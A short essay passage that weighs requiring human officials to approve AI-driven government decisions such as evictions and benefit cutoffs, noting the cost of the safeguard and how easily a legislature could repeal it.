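Governments could respond by requiring human approval for some decisions. A law could require a human judge to approve every eviction, or a human official to sign every order to cut off benefits, and give them a real right to refuse. This would preserve some of the resistance that stopped Yoon, if these people had time to read what they signed and could not easily lose their jobs for refusing. It would also be expensive, and the cost would grow as AI became better and cheaper than the officials. A government under pressure to save money could repeal the requirement by an ordinary vote, unless enough people outside it still had the power to object.
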